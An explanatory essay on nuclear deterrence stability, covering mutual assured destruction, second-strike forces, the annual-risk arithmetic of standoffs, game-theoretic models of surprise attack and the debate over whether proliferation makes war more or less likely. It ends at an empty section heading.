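# Stable Deterrence When Destructive Technology Spreads: Must a Few Groups Control It?

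## What is a Cold War-style standoff, and when is it stable?

The Cold War was the rivalry between the United States and the Soviet Union, with their allies, from the late 1940s to 1991. For much of that time, each of the two countries could have destroyed the other with nuclear weapons even after absorbing a nuclear attack, and neither attacked. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that each government expected the harm from the other's response to far outweigh anything it could gain by attacking. The result was a standoff, a lasting situation in which armed rivals don't attack because each fears the other's response.

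People disagree about whether such a standoff could last if many states, or even small groups, had weapons that powerful. One view is that it could not, and that this kind of peace depends on a few groups keeping strict control of the key technology, meaning the material, equipment or knowledge needed to make or use the weapon. Testing that view requires a few terms, many of which American defense analysts developed in the 1950s and 1960s.

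### The basic terms

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would hurt the attacker more than the attack would help it. A country can deter an attack even if it cannot stop incoming missiles. Neither superpower could have stopped more than a fraction of the other's missiles.

A country that relies on deterrence has to worry most about a first strike. A 1976 study aid for American officers, abridged in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In the Shadow of MAD* (2001), uses the term loosely for the first offensive nuclear move of a war. In the strict sense, which is the one that matters for deterrence, a first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's weapons before the other side can use them. If it succeeds, the victim has nothing left to retaliate with, so its threats to retaliate were empty.

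The remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter's 1959 essay *The Delicate Balance of Terror* centers on this capability. Introducing a reprint of it in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the editor John Loosbrock wrote that a country had to measure its deterrent by "what we would have left" after an attack, not by what it had beforehand. By that measure, a thousand bombers on a few known airfields may count for less than a few dozen missiles on submarines that nobody can find. The 1976 study aid also notes that disarming a rival takes a far greater force than retaliating does. The attacker has to find and destroy nearly all of the rival's weapons, while the rival can retaliate with the few that survive.

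Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to put a number on how much damage the Soviet Union would find unacceptable. His staff settled on the ability to survive a surprise Soviet attack and then destroy half of the Soviet Union's industrial capacity and 20 to 25% of its population, which they called "assured destruction." McNamara wanted a ceiling on the missile force because Air Force commanders were asking for some 10,000 Minuteman missiles, and the figures were not based on any close study of what Soviet leaders feared. His aide William Kaufmann later described assured destruction in Air & Space Forces Magazine as a "white lie" meant mainly to fend off the Air Force.

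Analysts never agreed on how much damage is enough to deter. *An Analysis of "Assured Destruction"* (Boylan, Brennan and Kahn, 1972), a critique written for the Pentagon, describes two opposing views. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, thought that any real political leader would regard even one hydrogen bomb on one of his own cities as a catastrophic blunder. Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, thought that Soviet leaders might accept heavy losses if they expected the United States to cease to exist and their own country to recover and dominate Europe. This disagreement affects how many holders (states or groups that have the weapon) a standoff could have, because if a little damage deters, a small arsenal is enough to take part. The paper objects that, by the assured-destruction standard, a state with about two submarines' worth of invulnerable missiles would count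 as the equal of the United States.

The phrase "mutual assured destruction" came from one of these critics, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a New York think tank. He pointed out in a 1969 newspaper article that the destruction would run both ways, and he put "mutual" in front of McNamara's term so that the initials would spell MAD. He accepted that mutual vulnerability might be unavoidable for a while, but he objected that the United States was treating it as a goal, and so building a system that would deliberately kill millions of civilians if it ever failed.

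The term "mutual assured destruction" can describe a situation in which each side could destroy the other after being attacked, or a doctrine under which a government plans for exactly that and little else. The doctrine was short-lived, if it existed at all. General Russell Dougherty, who once commanded the American bomber and missile force, insisted that planners never targeted cities as such, though he granted that strikes on military targets would have killed tens of millions. Payne (2021), in *Redefining "Stability" for the New Post-Cold War Era*, notes that declared American policy moved openly away from the idea from the mid-1970s. He also argues that the approach relied on sensible leaders for whom nothing short of national survival was worth the risk, and that the United States now faces opponents with more varied outlooks. This is a reason to doubt that mutual vulnerability will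 always deter, but the term still describes the Cold War accurately, because both societies remained open to destruction whatever the war plans contained.

On November 19, 2026, Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping jointly reaffirmed the premise that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." The wording comes from a 1985 statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the declaration contained no arms reductions and no timetable for negotiating any.

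### From one holder to nine

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945, when it built and used the first atomic bombs, until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By the mid-1960s both superpowers had secure retaliatory forces, meaning that enough of their weapons could survive a surprise attack to strike back. The Soviet Union reached rough parity in strategic weapons in the late 1960s, according to Dmitri Trenin's essay for the Carnegie Moscow Center. Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea have since brought the number of nuclear-armed states to nine. Together they had an estimated 12,187 warheads in January 2026, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), and Russia and the United States held about 83% of the usable ones. Iran is the nearest candidate for a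 tenth. It has about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to just short of weapons grade, and international inspectors have been unable to check the stockpile since June 2025, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iran tells U.N. nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

### Two kinds of stability

A standoff can be stable in two senses. It has crisis stability when neither side would gain by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. It has arms-race stability when neither side can gain a decisive advantage by building more or better weapons over a period of years.

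A new weapon can reduce crisis stability even if neither side adds missiles. Chyba (2020), in *New Technologies & Strategic Stability*, gives the example of missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Suppose two rivals have 100 missiles each, all in fixed silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker who fires all 100 destroys 50 silos and has no missiles left, while its victim still has 50. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can destroy all 100 silos with 20 missiles and still have 800 warheads, while its victim has none. Both sides know this, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first, even if neither wanted a war.

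If a country puts the same warheads on submarines that its enemy cannot locate, most of the temptation to strike first disappears, because the enemy cannot target them. Chyba adds that some of the fear remains, since the enemy may still worry about the size of the blow those submarines could deliver. Where and how a country deploys a weapon can matter as much as what the weapon can do.

For Chyba, crisis stability also requires that the situation withstand mistakes, such as a false warning, a misread signal, or a breakdown in the chain of command, even when neither side has a motive to attack. A standoff between two governments with invulnerable forces and no wish to fight could therefore still be unstable.

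Analysts disagreed about arms-race stability in the late 1960s. Carl Kaysen, an economist who had served in the Kennedy White House, argued that major deployments take years, which gives the rival time to respond. A build-up would therefore lead only to a new balance at a higher level, with more spending and more destruction if war came. Boylan and colleagues replied that rivals do not always respond. When the United States greatly expanded its air defenses in the 1950s, the Soviet Union did not significantly improve its bomber force in response. They also cited McNamara's own 1968 estimate that missile defenses and shelters costing $10 billion to $20 billion could cut American deaths in certain wars from 120 million to between 10 and 40 million. That estimate supports their case only if the Soviet Union did not build more missiles to overwhelm the defenses, which was the point in dispute.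 The two governments settled the matter for a time with a 1972 treaty that severely limited missile defense, so that each would stay exposed to attack by the other.

Whether the Cold War was stable in this sense depends on how strictly one reads the definition. Neither superpower ever became confident that it could disarm the other, so no build-up gave either side a decisive advantage. But both kept building weapons for decades, and Carnegie Moscow Center's Trenin describes each as constantly afraid that the other would find a way out of the "mutual suicide pact."

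A standoff that is stable in either sense can also leave room for wars elsewhere. The front line in Europe, where the two alliances kept most of their forces, stayed quiet. But American troops fought in Korea and Vietnam, Soviet troops fought in Afghanistan, and proxies fought in the Middle East and southern Africa. Millions of people died in these wars while the nuclear balance held. General Larry Welch, a former US Air Force chief of staff, writes in his foreword to Payne's paper that American nuclear forces had the job of preventing a war between the two alliances. He says that nobody expected them to deter other challenges, and that they did not.

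### Stability as a yearly risk

Annual risk, the probability that a standoff ends in catastrophic war in a given year, is a more useful measure than classifying standoffs as stable or unstable. The Cold War standoff lasted for decades, but it could have failed. In Trenin's judgment, it came close enough in 1962, when the superpowers confronted each other over Soviet missiles in Cuba, that luck played a part in the outcome.

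Small annual risks add up. Let p be the annual risk, and assume that it is the same every year and that each year is independent of the others. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − p. The chance of getting through T years in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself T times, or (1 − p)^T. The chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is whatever remains:

cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − p)^T

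With an annual risk of 1%, the cumulative risk over 50 years is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. With an annual risk of 0.1%, it is about 5%.

| Annual risk | Over 50 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 39% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 10% |
| 0.02% | 1% | 2% |

When the annual risk of war is low, multiplying it by the number of years gives a close estimate of the total risk. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (2012), course notes by the Stanford cryptographer Martin Hellman, uses this method to convert one chance in 10,000 a year to roughly 1% over a century. The method is inaccurate when the annual risk is high. At 1% a year, it gives a 100% chance of war within a century, but the correct figure is 63%.

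Nobody knows the real value of p, and nobody can observe it directly. In a preliminary analysis in 2008, Hellman put the risk of full-scale nuclear war at between 0.02% and 0.5% a year, a 25-fold range. He examined only one of the ways in which deterrence might fail, and any others would add to the total. This risk is harder to estimate than that of an accident at a power plant. Engineers can usually treat a cooling pump as either working or broken, but international crises vary in severity, and much depends on how particular people behave. Even so, Hellman argues that an estimate good only to within a factor of ten or a hundred is worth having. That seems right. A risk of one in 100 million a year comes to about one in a million over a century, and few people would rearrange the world's security to reduce it, though they might to reduce a risk of 1% a year.

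Historically, p has not stayed constant. It rises in a crisis and falls afterwards, and the worst years account for most of the total risk. One year at 10% carries about as much risk as a century at 0.1%. The long-run trend matters even more. According to the journal article *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, even a very low annual likelihood leads to near certainty over enough years if it does not decrease. If it does decrease, the total risk can stay limited. For example, an annual risk that starts at 1% and halves every ten years adds up to only about 18% over all future time. A standoff is therefore worth far more if it gives the annual risk time to fall.

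A few decades without catastrophe are weak evidence of how stable a standoff is. If the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.1%, the chance of getting through 50 years without one is about 95%, and if the annual risk is 1%, the chance is still about 61%.

### Necessary, sufficient, or neither

The claim that deterrence needs a few groups in control can now be split into two questions.

If a standoff can last only among a small number of holders, then proliferation, the spread of a weapon or key technology to new holders, should raise the annual risk of breakdown until no standoff could be expected to endure. A long and reasonably safe standoff among many holders would be evidence against this. If "reasonably safe" means a 95% chance of getting through a century, the annual risk has to average about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

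Whether a small number of holders is sufficient for stability is a separate question from whether it is necessary. If it is sufficient, two or three well-armed rivals should be safe largely because they are few. Evidence that the two Cold War superpowers ran a high annual risk of war would count against this, even though the war never came. A small number might be necessary but not sufficient, or it might help without being either.

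The word "few" also needs care. By 1964 five states had tested nuclear weapons, so the Cold War was two-sided only in the sense that two of them had nearly all the weapons. The number of states that have built a bomb also differs from the number that control the technology to do so. Trenin thinks that virtually any country with some resources and a determined leadership could go nuclear if it were willing to bear ostracism and perhaps military strikes. If he is right, the present total of nine partly reflects how many governments were willing to accept those consequences, and is a poor measure of how many could build a bomb.

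## What must be true for two armed rivals to deter each other?

A standoff between two rivals is the easiest kind to analyze because each side has only one opponent to watch. Even so, two rivals who would both prefer peace can end up at war, because each may attack for fear that the other is about to.

### The fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) illustrates the problem with a burglary. A householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think that the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, so each has a reason to fire first in self-defense.

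The table below shows when that reason is good enough. Suppose two rivals, A and B, are in a crisis. The table lists how much A values each possible outcome, and B's values are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0 | −100 |
| A strikes | −20 | −60 |

Neither side wants a war, because both do best if both wait. But suppose A thinks B will strike with probability q. A's expected payoff is −100q if it waits and −20(1 − q) − 60q, or −20 − 40q, if it strikes. Striking is better when 60q is greater than 20, so A will strike if it thinks the chance that B will strike is more than one third.

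Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this kind of threshold the "critical risk" in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960). He argued that any new weapon or deployment should be judged partly by whether it raises or lowers the other side's critical risk. Schelling reached the same test by comparing two mistakes. If A strikes when B would have waited, A ends up 20 worse off than if it had waited too. If A waits and B strikes, A gets −100 instead of the −60 it would have got by striking, which leaves it 40 worse off. A should therefore strike when the odds that B will attack are better than 20 to 40, or one to two.

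Now suppose that both sides have weapons that an attack cannot destroy. Striking first brings heavy retaliation, so its value falls to −95, and the value of both striking falls to −100. A can expect −100q from waiting and −95 − 5q from striking. Waiting is better for every q below 1 and equally good at q = 1, so A never gains by striking. The rivals trust each other no more than before, but neither now has a reason to attack out of suspicion.

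Schelling also asked whether mutual fear could turn a small suspicion into a war. A might fear B a little, B might fear A's fear, and so on. He found that this does not happen between two rivals who calculate coolly and who both know the chance that the other will attack through madness or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each side in the first table, it is below one third, so neither has a reason to strike in self-defense, and each can see that the other has none. The risk stays at 20%. But if the chance is 40% for B, A will strike, and B, knowing this, will strike too. War is then certain, even if A would never have attacked by mistake.

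Each rival's fear of attack does increase the other's when people act from nerves or depend on warning systems that make errors. A radar operator may mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. For a given amount of money, a government can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. A government that thinks an attack has become more likely will reasonably demand less evidence before it retaliates. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, and when its rival sees that, the rival also demands less evidence.

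The effect of a shock depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose that for every percentage point by which one side's chance of attacking rises, the other side's chance rises by half a point. A shock that initially adds one point to side A's chance will add a total of 1/(1 − 0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.3 points, once both sides have finished reacting. If each side reacts with 0.9 of a point, the total is more than 5 points. In Schelling's model, the chances of attack settle only if the product of the two reactions is less than 1.

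Each side therefore benefits when its enemy feels secure. Schelling compares the rivals to two distrustful partners who keep separate padlocks on the same vault. If one of them cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy him one. Similarly, a rich country might gain by paying for its enemy's warning system.

### The conditions for deterrence

Most of the conditions for deterrence are about the numbers in the table, and the rest are about how well each side can judge and control what happens.

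Each rival must have enough weapons left after an attack to strike back. Schelling compares a standoff without this condition to a gunfight in a television western, where either man can kill the other but only the one who shoots first lives. If both were sure they could shoot back, neither would gain by drawing first. The condition fails when weapons are easy to find and destroy.

The victim also has to know who attacked. With only two holders this is nearly automatic, though a third party can still stage an incident that each rival blames on the other. Strategists call a war that starts this way a catalytic war. The condition is harder to meet as weapons spread, because there are more suspects.

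The rival must value peace enough to have something to lose by attacking. Ellsberg pointed out that a government's view of peace can worsen for reasons unrelated to nuclear weapons, such as an uprising at home, defeat in a limited war or the loss of allies. Suppose that a government in the first table came to value continued peace at −30 instead of 0. It would then prefer a first strike, at −20, even if it were sure that the other side would never attack. Some people may not be deterred by any threat. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

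A threat has to be believable as well as painful. In *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence*, Kugler and Zagare (1990) call a threat capable if carrying it out would hurt the other side, and credible if the side making it would rather carry it out than give in. A nuclear power's threat to destroy a rival's cities over a minor border dispute is capable but hardly credible, since the rival could retaliate in kind. Schelling's answer is a "threat that leaves something to chance." A government that sends troops into a disputed area may not be sure it can avoid a war there, and its rival cannot be sure either. This makes the threat more believable, but only because the risk of an unwanted war is real.

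Each rival must be able to get orders to its weapons after an attack and prevent anyone from firing them without orders. Schelling doubted that any government fully controls its own decisions in a crisis. Its actions may depend on who is in the room, which studies the staff have finished, and how an officer with delegated authority reads the situation. Protecting weapons from attack can also make them harder to control. For a time, the United States kept some nuclear bombers in the air around the clock so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them, and Bostrom notes that this raised the risk of accidental or unauthorized attack.

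Leaders need time to check a warning of attack. Missiles take time to arrive, so a country that detects a launch can fire its own missiles before the incoming ones hit them. Brito and Intriligator (1974), in *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race*, built this delay into a mathematical model of a missile war. Being able to launch on warning makes a first strike by the other side less attractive, but leaders who rely on it have to decide within the flight time of a missile, on evidence that may be false. A government whose weapons can survive an attack can wait to see whether any warheads explode before it responds.

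For two rivals to deter each other, neither can have an effective defense of its cities. If A could shoot down most of what B fires in retaliation, B's threat would no longer deter A. Even a defense that could not stop a full attack can worry a rival, because it might stop the few missiles the rival has left after a first strike. Defending weapons, however, strengthens deterrence. Schelling observed that a defense with only an even chance of saving Chicago would be discouraging, but one that saved a large part of the American striking force might be more than enough to guarantee a prohibitive retaliation.

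Finally, the gains from conquest must not be too large. Chassang and Padro i Miquel describe the usual logic of deterrence as a balance between the short-run gain from a surprise attack and the long-run harm from the conflict that follows. If seizing a rival's territory or industry were worth an extra 30 points to a successful attacker, the −20 in the first table would become +10, and each side would want to strike regardless of what it thought the other intended. Bostrom thinks the main attraction of a nuclear first strike in the real world is relief from the fear of suffering one. He reports that some scholars attribute part of the long peace to a decline in the economic value of conquest, and he warns that new technology could raise that value again, for example by making land or raw materials more valuable.

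These conditions don't all have to hold perfectly, and strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Secure weapons compensate for the most. A country that has them can tolerate poor warning and slow decisions, and also a good deal of suspicion, as the second set of payoffs shows.

### Deployment and numbers

Chyba's example of missiles in silos, from the discussion of crisis stability, assumed that two warheads were sure to destroy one silo. Real warheads sometimes miss or fail. Suppose instead that each warhead independently has an 80% chance of destroying its target silo. One warhead per silo would leave about 20 silos out of 100. With two per silo, each silo would have a 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, chance of surviving, so about 4 would be left.

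The attack's 200 warheads require only 20 missiles if each carries ten, as in Chyba's example, but 200 missiles if each carries one.

Missiles with many warheads are also better targets. In Brito and Intriligator's model, the number of warheads that one attacking warhead can expect to destroy is the chance that it destroys the silo multiplied by the number of warheads inside. If that chance is 0.8, an attacker expects to destroy only 0.8 warheads for each one it uses against single-warhead missiles, so it uses up more than it destroys. Against ten-warhead missiles, it expects to destroy 8 for each one it uses.

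Whether 4 surviving silos are enough to deter depends on the disagreement, described earlier, over how much damage leaders will accept. Four is also only an average, and there is about a 1.7% chance (0.96 multiplied by itself 100 times) that every silo is destroyed. If the attacker adds a third warhead per silo, for a total of 300, there is still about a 55% chance that at least one silo survives. A leader who regards the loss of one city as a catastrophe would find that a terrible gamble, though one who would accept heavy losses might not. The real uncertainty is greater, because a single flaw in a guidance system could make many warheads miss at once, and because the victim might launch its missiles before the attacker's warheads arrived.

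This arithmetic does not apply to submarines that the attacker cannot find. Bostrom notes that strategists widely thought it practically impossible to eliminate an enemy's missile submarines in an opening attack. From 1985, the Soviet Union gained similar protection on land by putting missiles on trucks. Large numbers of hardened silos can also protect a country's forces, but a silo force big enough to survive an attack may be big enough to carry one out.

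Adding weapons can even weaken deterrence. Ellsberg's example was American medium-range missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they added little to the retaliation it had to fear. But they would have added a lot to an American first strike. They therefore made waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union without making an attack much more dangerous. In the first table, if the loss from being struck is 140 instead of 100, and nothing else changes, the critical risk falls from one third to one fifth. Ellsberg contrasted these missiles with submarines and with hardened or mobile missiles, which raise the critical risk because they threaten retaliation without adding much to a first strike.

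### The Intriligator-Brito model

The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito modeled how the size of two arsenals affects the chance of war. As Kugler and Zagare describe the model, each side has two damage thresholds. If a side expects more damage than its upper threshold, it will not start a war. If it expects less than its lower threshold, it will still consider war as a way to settle a dispute. Between the two, it is not inclined to attack, but it is not reliably deterred either. Intriligator called this middle condition "jittery deterrence." McNamara's staff had tried to set a practical upper threshold for Soviet leaders. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that they wanted the bombers, the land-based missiles and the submarines each to be able to deliver the equivalent of 400 megatons.

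An invented example shows how the thresholds work. Suppose that 100 surviving missiles are enough to deter either side, that fewer than 20 are not enough, and that each attacking missile has a 50% chance of destroying one enemy missile. Both sides have the same number of missiles, and an attacker fires all of its own.

| Missiles on each side | Left after a surprise attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
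| 30 | 15 | Either side may attack |
| 100 | 50 | Jittery deterrence |
| 300 | 150 | Each side deters the other |

When both sides can retaliate above the other's upper threshold, they are in what Intriligator and Brito call the cone of mutual deterrence, a region that widens on a graph as arsenals grow. Schelling had earlier calculated this effect, assuming the same even chance of a hit and the same need for 100 surviving missiles. A country with 200 missiles loses its deterrent if its rival has just over 200. With 400 missiles, it keeps its deterrent until the rival has more than 800, and with 800, until the rival has more than 2,400. Cheating and miscounting that would upset deterrence between small arsenals can therefore be harmless between large ones. Schelling concluded that an agreed limit on missiles might be more stabilizing if it were set high.

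Two countries that start with no weapons have to pass through the dangerous region to reach the cone. The superpowers did not build up evenly, so at one stage the United States could deter the Soviet Union but the Soviet Union could not yet deter the United States, and peace depended on American restraint. Intriligator and Brito say the superpowers reached the cone around 1974. Both are usually thought to have had secure retaliatory forces about a decade earlier, so it is uncertain how long the dangerous passage lasted.

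In this model, disarmament can make war more likely. If both sides in the example cut their forces from 300 missiles to 30, they go back through jittery deterrence to a point where either may attack. In *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, Intriligator and Brito (1984) concluded that arms races and disarming races can each lead to either war or peace. They argued that the superpowers' build-up in the 1960s and 1970s made war less likely and provided insurance against better weapons. In the example, if improved accuracy raised the chance of a hit from 50% to 80%, rivals with 300 missiles each would keep only 60 after an attack, which is too few, while rivals with 600 each would keep 120.

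They also found that competition in the quality of weapons can reduce crisis stability, and that sometimes no reasonable number of missiles can offset this. If each missile carries ten warheads, and each warhead has an even chance of hitting its target, an attacker of equal strength can aim ten warheads at every silo. About one silo in a thousand would survive, so each side would need roughly 100,000 missiles to have 100 left after an attack.

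Defenses have much the same effect in the model. If one side in the cone builds an effective defense, the other can no longer deter it, and both must go through another period of instability. If both build one, neither can use nuclear weapons to deter a large conventional war. Intriligator made an exception for a thin defense, one that could stop an accidental launch or a small attack by a minor nuclear power but not a full retaliation.

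In *Arms Races and War Initiation*, the sociologist Thomas Mayer (1986) objected that these results depend on questionable assumptions about when leaders would attack and what a nuclear war would be like. He built two sets of alternative models, and in most of them arms races were unlikely to produce a stable peace. Cutting both sides' weapons to moderate levels did not raise the chance of war and might lower it, though near-complete disarmament remained hazardous if security depends on being able to hurt the enemy. In at least one model, mutual deterrence might be impossible at any level of weapons. In *Mayer's Alternative to the I-B Model*, Intriligator and Brito (1986) granted that new assumptions can change the results dramatically, but said that Mayer's variations still supported their main point.

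Mayer's results are compatible with that point if it means only that more weapons do not always mean more danger, but they are much harder to reconcile with any general case for large arsenals. The silo arithmetic suggests that the models disagree because a build-up helps only if each side's weapons are hard to destroy. Two countries that already have secure submarines may gain very little from a larger force, and could probably make deep cuts before leaving the cone.

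### Equal strength and a dissatisfied rival

Intriligator and Brito belong to a school that expects two well-armed nuclear powers to keep the peace almost automatically. *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, a survey of the field, calls this school structural deterrence theory. Its members hold that the chance of deliberate war approaches zero as war becomes more destructive, which leaves accidents as the main danger.

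Kugler and Zagare disagree. They assume that leaders still decide on war as they did before 1945, by comparing what they could gain from fighting with what they would get from leaving things alone. They start from power transition theory, which deals with a dominant state satisfied with the international order and a rising challenger that may not be. While the dominant state is clearly ahead, the challenger is too weak to force a change, and peace is likely. Once the two are about equal, the challenger can back its demands with force. In the historical record that Kugler and Zagare use, about half of such transitions between major powers led to a major war.

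They then examine when equality leads to war, using a game in which each state can accept the status quo or challenge it. If both leaders judge the balance of strength correctly and would rather fight than give in, neither challenges, even if both dislike the status quo. But in their model, a dissatisfied leader who is willing to take risks overrates his own strength and challenges because he expects the other side to back down. A cautious opponent does back down, but any other opponent resists, which leads to a war that both sides like less than the status quo.

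The historical part of this argument is weaker than the rest. The wars in the record were fought without nuclear weapons, so they cannot show whether leaders think about nuclear war the same way they thought about earlier wars, which is the question in dispute. Transitions are also rare. By Kugler and Zagare's count, they took up less than 5% of the preceding century.

Still, Kugler and Zagare can explain why no war broke out during the dangerous passage, which is hard to explain with the Intriligator-Brito model. One could say that the United States did not attack because it was content with the world as it was. That is harder to say of the Soviet Union in its bitter dispute with China, when China's nuclear force was small and new. Kugler and Zagare think that, under the model, peace in that case can only have been luck, whereas their own theory predicts peace when one side is far ahead.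 The two theories are harder to tell apart after about 1974 because both allow for peace between equals, though for Kugler and Zagare it also requires that dissatisfied leaders avoid serious risks.

Their objection also holds without the rest of their theory. Surviving weapons deter a leader only if he or she believes the other side would use them. A leader who wrongly doubts this can start a war even inside the cone, and building more missiles may not correct the mistake.

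### When a first strike is safe

A standoff can also fail when the leaders on both sides are well informed and want peace. Bostrom shows this with "safe first strike," a counterfactual Cold War in which only large, technologically advanced states can build nuclear weapons, so proliferation plays no part. He changes three technical facts: missile submarines are easy to track, nuclear weapons are more fragile, so one explosion destroys others over a much wider area, and missile launches are so hard to detect that neither side can fire back before the attack arrives.

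Under these conditions it might have been impossible to build a secure retaliatory force, however much either side spent. The side that struck first would have survived fairly unharmed, or at least expected to, since war planners at the time largely ignored the possible effects of smoke on the climate. The other side would have been destroyed. This is Schelling's problem in its worst form. If a side would suffer almost no harm by striking first but would be destroyed if it were struck, the critical risk is close to zero, and a slight suspicion is enough to start a war.

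This thought experiment does not show how likely such a world was. But none of the three changes is absurd, and the first is a current concern because better sensors and AI might make submarines easier to find. Limiting the weapons to two states would not have made that world safe. The two Cold War powers could deter each other partly because the ocean happened to be a good place to hide missiles.

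## Do more nuclear-armed states make war more or less likely?

Two nuclear-armed states form one pair that could go to war. Nine form 36 pairs and 20 form 190, since the number of pairs among n states is n(n − 1)/2. These numbers make proliferation look very dangerous, and most people who work on nuclear policy think it is. The Center for Global Security Research (2025) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, for example, holds that keeping the peace becomes a larger and more complex problem as the number of nuclear powers grows.

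Some well-known scholars disagree. They accept that each new nuclear-armed state is one more that could start a nuclear war. But they think nuclear weapons make both their owners and their owners' enemies more careful, and that this caution can outweigh the risk from having more such states.

### How much more careful?

The count of pairs overstates the danger, because many pairs have nothing to fight about. Britain and France both have nuclear weapons, for example, but nobody expects a war between them. The most obvious nuclear rivalries today are between the United States and each of Russia, China and North Korea, and between India and each of Pakistan and China. If each of these five were as dangerous as the Cold War rivalry, the total risk would be about five times as high. That would be a serious increase, but far less than the 36 times implied by counting every pair.

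Counting holders instead of pairs gives a simpler test. If each holder independently has the same probability q of starting a nuclear war in a given year, the chance that at least one of n holders starts one that year is 1 − (1 − q)^n, which is close to nq when q is small. Going from two holders to nine therefore lowers the total risk only if q falls below two ninths, or about 22%, of its old value.

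| Holders | Pairs | Total annual risk if q stays at 0.5% | q that would keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 3 | 1.5% | 0.33% |
| 9 | 36 | 4.4% | 0.11% |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5% | 0.05% |

The earlier standard for a reasonably safe standoff was a total risk of one in 2,000 a year. Two nuclear-armed states would meet it if each contributed a risk of about one in 4,000, but with nine states, each could contribute only about one in 18,000.

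Nuclear-armed states don't act independently, since the same crisis can push two of them toward war at once. Still, to meet the test, optimists have to show that nuclear weapons make governments several times more cautious than the two superpowers were, rather than just more cautious than they would be without the weapons.

### Waltz's case for caution

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz (1981) made the best-known case that more nuclear-armed states make war less likely. He argued that leaders often misjudge how a conventional war will go, and that they take the risk partly because they expect to survive a defeat. Japan, for example, attacked the United States in 1941 counting on a chain of events that was possible but unlikely. A leader who faces nuclear retaliation doesn't need to judge the odds precisely, because the prospect of losing even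 one city, let alone ten, is reason enough to stop.

Waltz thought nuclear deterrence would work on almost any ruler. Rulers don't have to be wise or even very rational, he argued, as long as they want a country left to rule. He pointed to Idi Amin of Uganda and Muammar Qaddafi of Libya, two leaders often cited as too reckless to trust with a bomb. Amin stopped goading Britain as soon as it seemed British troops might come, and Qaddafi kept his 1977 clashes with Egypt from escalating.

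Waltz also thought a small force would be enough to deter an attack. An attacker has to know how many warheads its victim has and where they all are, and has to be sure that none will move before the attack arrives. In 1962 the American air command that would have attacked the Soviet missiles in Cuba promised to destroy 90% of them but would not promise 100%. If each of ten warheads has a 90% chance of being destroyed, at least one will survive about 65% of the time. A poor country could improve the chances that some of its weapons survive by deploying ten real ones and ten dummies. Waltz asked whether Libya would try to destroy Israel's weapons if two surviving bombs might fall on Tripoli and Benghazi.

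In his view, weak states even have an advantage in making nuclear threats. The United States had to convince the Soviet Union that it would risk its own cities to defend West Germany. A weak state with the bomb only has to convince its enemies that it would use it rather than cease to exist, which is much easier to believe.

Waltz's claim was narrower than his paper's subtitle, "More May Be Better," suggests. He thought a world with two great powers was safer than one with several, because each knows exactly who threatens it and relies on its own strength instead of on allies who might desert. He expected new nuclear-armed states to do little harm because they would be too weak to upset this arrangement. If they did use their weapons, he wrote, "the world will not end," and the superpowers would probably stay out. He also expected the weapons to spread slowly, perhaps reaching ten to eighteen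 states someday, and he thought it fortunate that the spread would be slow.

His argument therefore supports a world with two dominant nuclear powers and a gradually growing number of minor ones. It offers much less support for a world with three or more great nuclear powers, which China's rise is producing, and hardly any for one where small groups with no territory to lose have nuclear weapons.

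Waltz's ideas belong to the theory of the nuclear revolution. According to *Just Like Yesterday* (2023), a review of recent criticism of the theory, its premise is that nuclear weapons make military victory between nuclear-armed states impossible. The superpowers kept building weapons after each had a secure force, although the premise implies that they should have stopped competing by then. At least some leaders therefore either did not believe the premise or did not act on it.

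The answer also depends on whether one counts conventional wars or only nuclear ones. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, describes a "stability-instability paradox" in which two rivals who become confident that neither will start a nuclear war may feel safer about fighting a conventional one. More secure weapons could then reduce the number of nuclear wars but lead to more wars overall. A conventional war can also escalate to a nuclear one by accident. Schram, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, models this risk formally, with conventional forces affecting how long a war lasts and so how likely an accidental nuclear exchange is. A government that wants to avoid nuclear war may therefore need larger conventional forces.

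### Two formal arguments for proliferation

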